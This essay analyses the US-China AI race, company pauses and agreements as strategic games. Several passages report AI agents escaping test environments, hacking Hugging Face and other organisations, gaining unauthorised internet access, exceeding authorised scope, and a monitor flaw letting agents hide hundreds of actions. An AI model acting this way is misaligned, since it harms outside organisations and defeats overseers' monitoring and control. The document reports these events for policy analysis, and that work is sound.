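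A September 2026 paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham finds that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. If each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, AI must make research more than 1.5 times as fast with each doubling to sustain acceleration. Even a large, useful speed-up can fall below that threshold, and the doublings will then come further and further apart unless the company keeps adding people and computers.

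Anthropic's figures and Cunningham's finding are compatible because the figures measure how much of the work AI leads, while the finding concerns whether the effect is strong enough to reinforce itself. In RAND's model of economic growth, leads rarely became extreme unless quality gaps widened by themselves, and the race does not yet seem to have entered that dangerous range. But the share of work that AI leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, so it is risky to assume that Cunningham's finding will hold for long.

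### Why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI then suspended parts of its training for two weeks. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs then resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

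Anthropic at first saw no need to follow. It claimed that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August. Within two weeks, it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. Both companies also built new monitoring. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenAI system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and stops the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

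OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and internal use of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to escape the strengthened environments and exposed flaws for OpenAI to repair. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

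In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. OpenAI stopped without any promise from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company to do the same, so it evidently judged that racing at full speed was not always its best choice. This is modest evidence against the claim that competitive pressure always prevails.

However, a "pause" in those games means giving up the prize or slowing down for the whole race, and neither company did anything like that. OpenAI's 11 days in September amount to about 9 percent of a four-month lead. Even with the two weeks in the summer counted as a complete stop, the total is 25 days, or about a fifth of the lead. The pauses also affected research, not sales, so customers kept paying. OpenAI quickly made up for GPT-6.1 Astra too, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra by 18 November.

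OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but a company under scrutiny has a strong incentive to emphasize what it gives up for safety. OpenAI may also have had little choice. A model that attacks other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and a developer that can't contain its models can't safely train better ones. Pausing to fix its security may therefore help a company in that position compete.

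A pause of several months by a company whose rival was about to overtake it would be better evidence, but no company has tried one yet. These events fit reasonably well with Tan's expectation that warning shots change little without government action. The July accident led to real changes, but they did not prevent another escape two months later, and both companies went back to training more capable models.

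### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

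Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. His proposal therefore depends heavily on estimates of China's lag. American companies can take eight extra months in total if their lead is eight months, four if it is four, and none if Stanford is right that the gap has closed. Because this limit covers all slowdowns combined, companies that used up a four-month lead after one accident couldn't slow down again after a second.

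Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. That could fit either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Companies in either game would gladly sign a call for everyone to slow down, so the endorsements of Amodei's essay can't show what any of them would do once its rivals had slowed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Bessent later said that each side would also share its methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China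 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that a human should be involved before either country launches a major military operation. Xi also urged the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control. At the same gathering, Trump publicly opposed global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

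None of this slows anyone's research. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defense against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The talks are good evidence that both governments see shared dangers, but they give little reason to think either would slow down to avoid them. The warning channel could still be valuable in a crisis, because a government could use it to ask whether a failure in its systems was an accident or an attack. Mistaking one for the other could be disastrous if rivals were threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

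### One race or several?

China may not be trying to win the race that most of the models describe. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers and most of the country's AI industry care more about making models efficient, getting people to use them and building them into physical machines than about reaching AGI. He said DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about achieving AGI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* observes that if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered, the United States would have a decisive advantage, because four of its companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

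Chan traces China's approach partly to its limited computing power and capital, which makes the approach a less reliable sign of what China wants. If China prefers robots and factories to superintelligence, it will keep that preference when it gets more chips. But if it is merely short of chips, it may join the race as soon as it can. It is hard to tell which is true while American export controls keep China short of chips.

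Other analysts see China's several goals as a threat in themselves. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades. It argues that China's open models and its manufacturing strength reinforce each other. Cheap models spread quickly through factories, warehouses and robots, and the experience gained there supports further progress. Ding similarly argues that the countries that spread a technology most widely gain the most from it. On this view, China could reach AGI several months after the United States and still end up in the stronger position.

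Amodei fears a Chinese lead at the frontier. He expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies avoid, and he thinks China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. Bauschard accepts that the United States needs strong defenses but thinks Amodei skips several steps between a good model and military dominance, since drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. He also points out that Amodei warns of AI systems escaping human control but assumes Chinese systems will obey their government.

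Bauschard's most serious objection is that a large American lead might provoke China. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. This is Fearon's logic of preventive war, and here the leader's success causes the danger. A larger lead is therefore not always safer, though it doesn't follow that the United States would be safer behind.

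Chinese models can do harm without being the most advanced. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Because anyone can download GLM-5.3, the danger comes from criminals everywhere as much as from the Chinese state, and winning the race to AGI would not remove it.

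### Who promoted the idea of a race

American companies have encouraged the belief in a race for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based largely on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the story to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, later a co-author of the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

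Many of these people stood to gain. Wang's company, Scale AI, received a $249 million defense contract in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive spoke of having to "dominate", won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing Situational Awareness, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

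The idea also affected policy. According to Transformer, officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever got it first a decisive strategic advantage. Racing looks most attractive under those assumptions, and the administration tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but used it to argue for lighter regulation. Because the idea can support such different policies, it probably has little influence on which one a government chooses.

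A claim isn't false just because companies profit from it. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who make this one sincerely believe it, and China announced its ambitions before most of the lobbying began. Transformer also has its own interests. Its main funder is a foundation that also supported CSET and RAND, two of the organisations it describes as having shaped the Biden policy. The history is most useful as a reason to ask for evidence about China's actual plans, because in a stag hunt, repeated warnings that the rival is racing can help start a race that neither side would otherwise have chosen.

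### How a small lag could still become decisive

The short leads of the past three years are reassuring only if the conditions that produced them last. People did most of the research in those years. If AI takes over the research and progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. Seventeen changes at the top of an index are weak evidence about a period in which the leader's own models do most of the research.

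Followers also depend on what leaders release. Chinese companies can train on the answers of American models because American companies sell access to them. A leader that kept its best model for its own research would prevent followers from training on that model's answers, and its rank on a public index would then understate its lead. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a laboratory can hold a model that outsiders haven't tested. If companies start keeping their best models private for months at a time, their real leads could grow while the measured ones stay short.

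A lead of a few months can still be valuable in a particular field, depending on how its holder uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and it let selected partners use the model for repairs before the public could have it. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capability, so defenders had roughly half a year to repair their systems. A hostile developer with the same lead could have spent those months breaking into them, though that would have fallen far short of disarming a nuclear power.

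### The six questions and the record so far

The winner's prize has been modest in markets, where the lead has passed between companies and several have prospered. There is no evidence about the size of the prize in war, because no state has yet used a lead in AI to force a rival to give in.

The United States tries to slow China through its control of chips rather than its lead in models. The H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, is the most advanced that China can buy with a licence, and in November the Commerce Department also moved to restrict the chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States was due to expire within days. Each country can slow the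 other if it accepts some harm to itself, an option that most of the formal models leave out.

Companies clearly earn revenue from intermediate steps toward AGI. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

Accidents have hurt outsiders as well as the developers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company lost research time and some of its reputation, which gave it a reason to take care, but it suffered only part of the harm. These accidents were small enough to learn from, unlike the single fatal disaster in most of the models.

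Rivals know much less about each other's precautions than about each other's products. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so a competitor could have wrongly believed for three weeks that the pause was continuing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such delays make mutual restraint fragile. Outside evaluators can help by checking a company's precautions. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw that would have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI replied that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

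The agreements reached so far require very little. A company can admit evaluators without slowing down, and a government can promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions without letting anyone check. An agreement on the pace of development would need inspectors with the kind of access OpenAI's evaluators had, in both Chinese and American laboratories, and neither government has publicly offered that.
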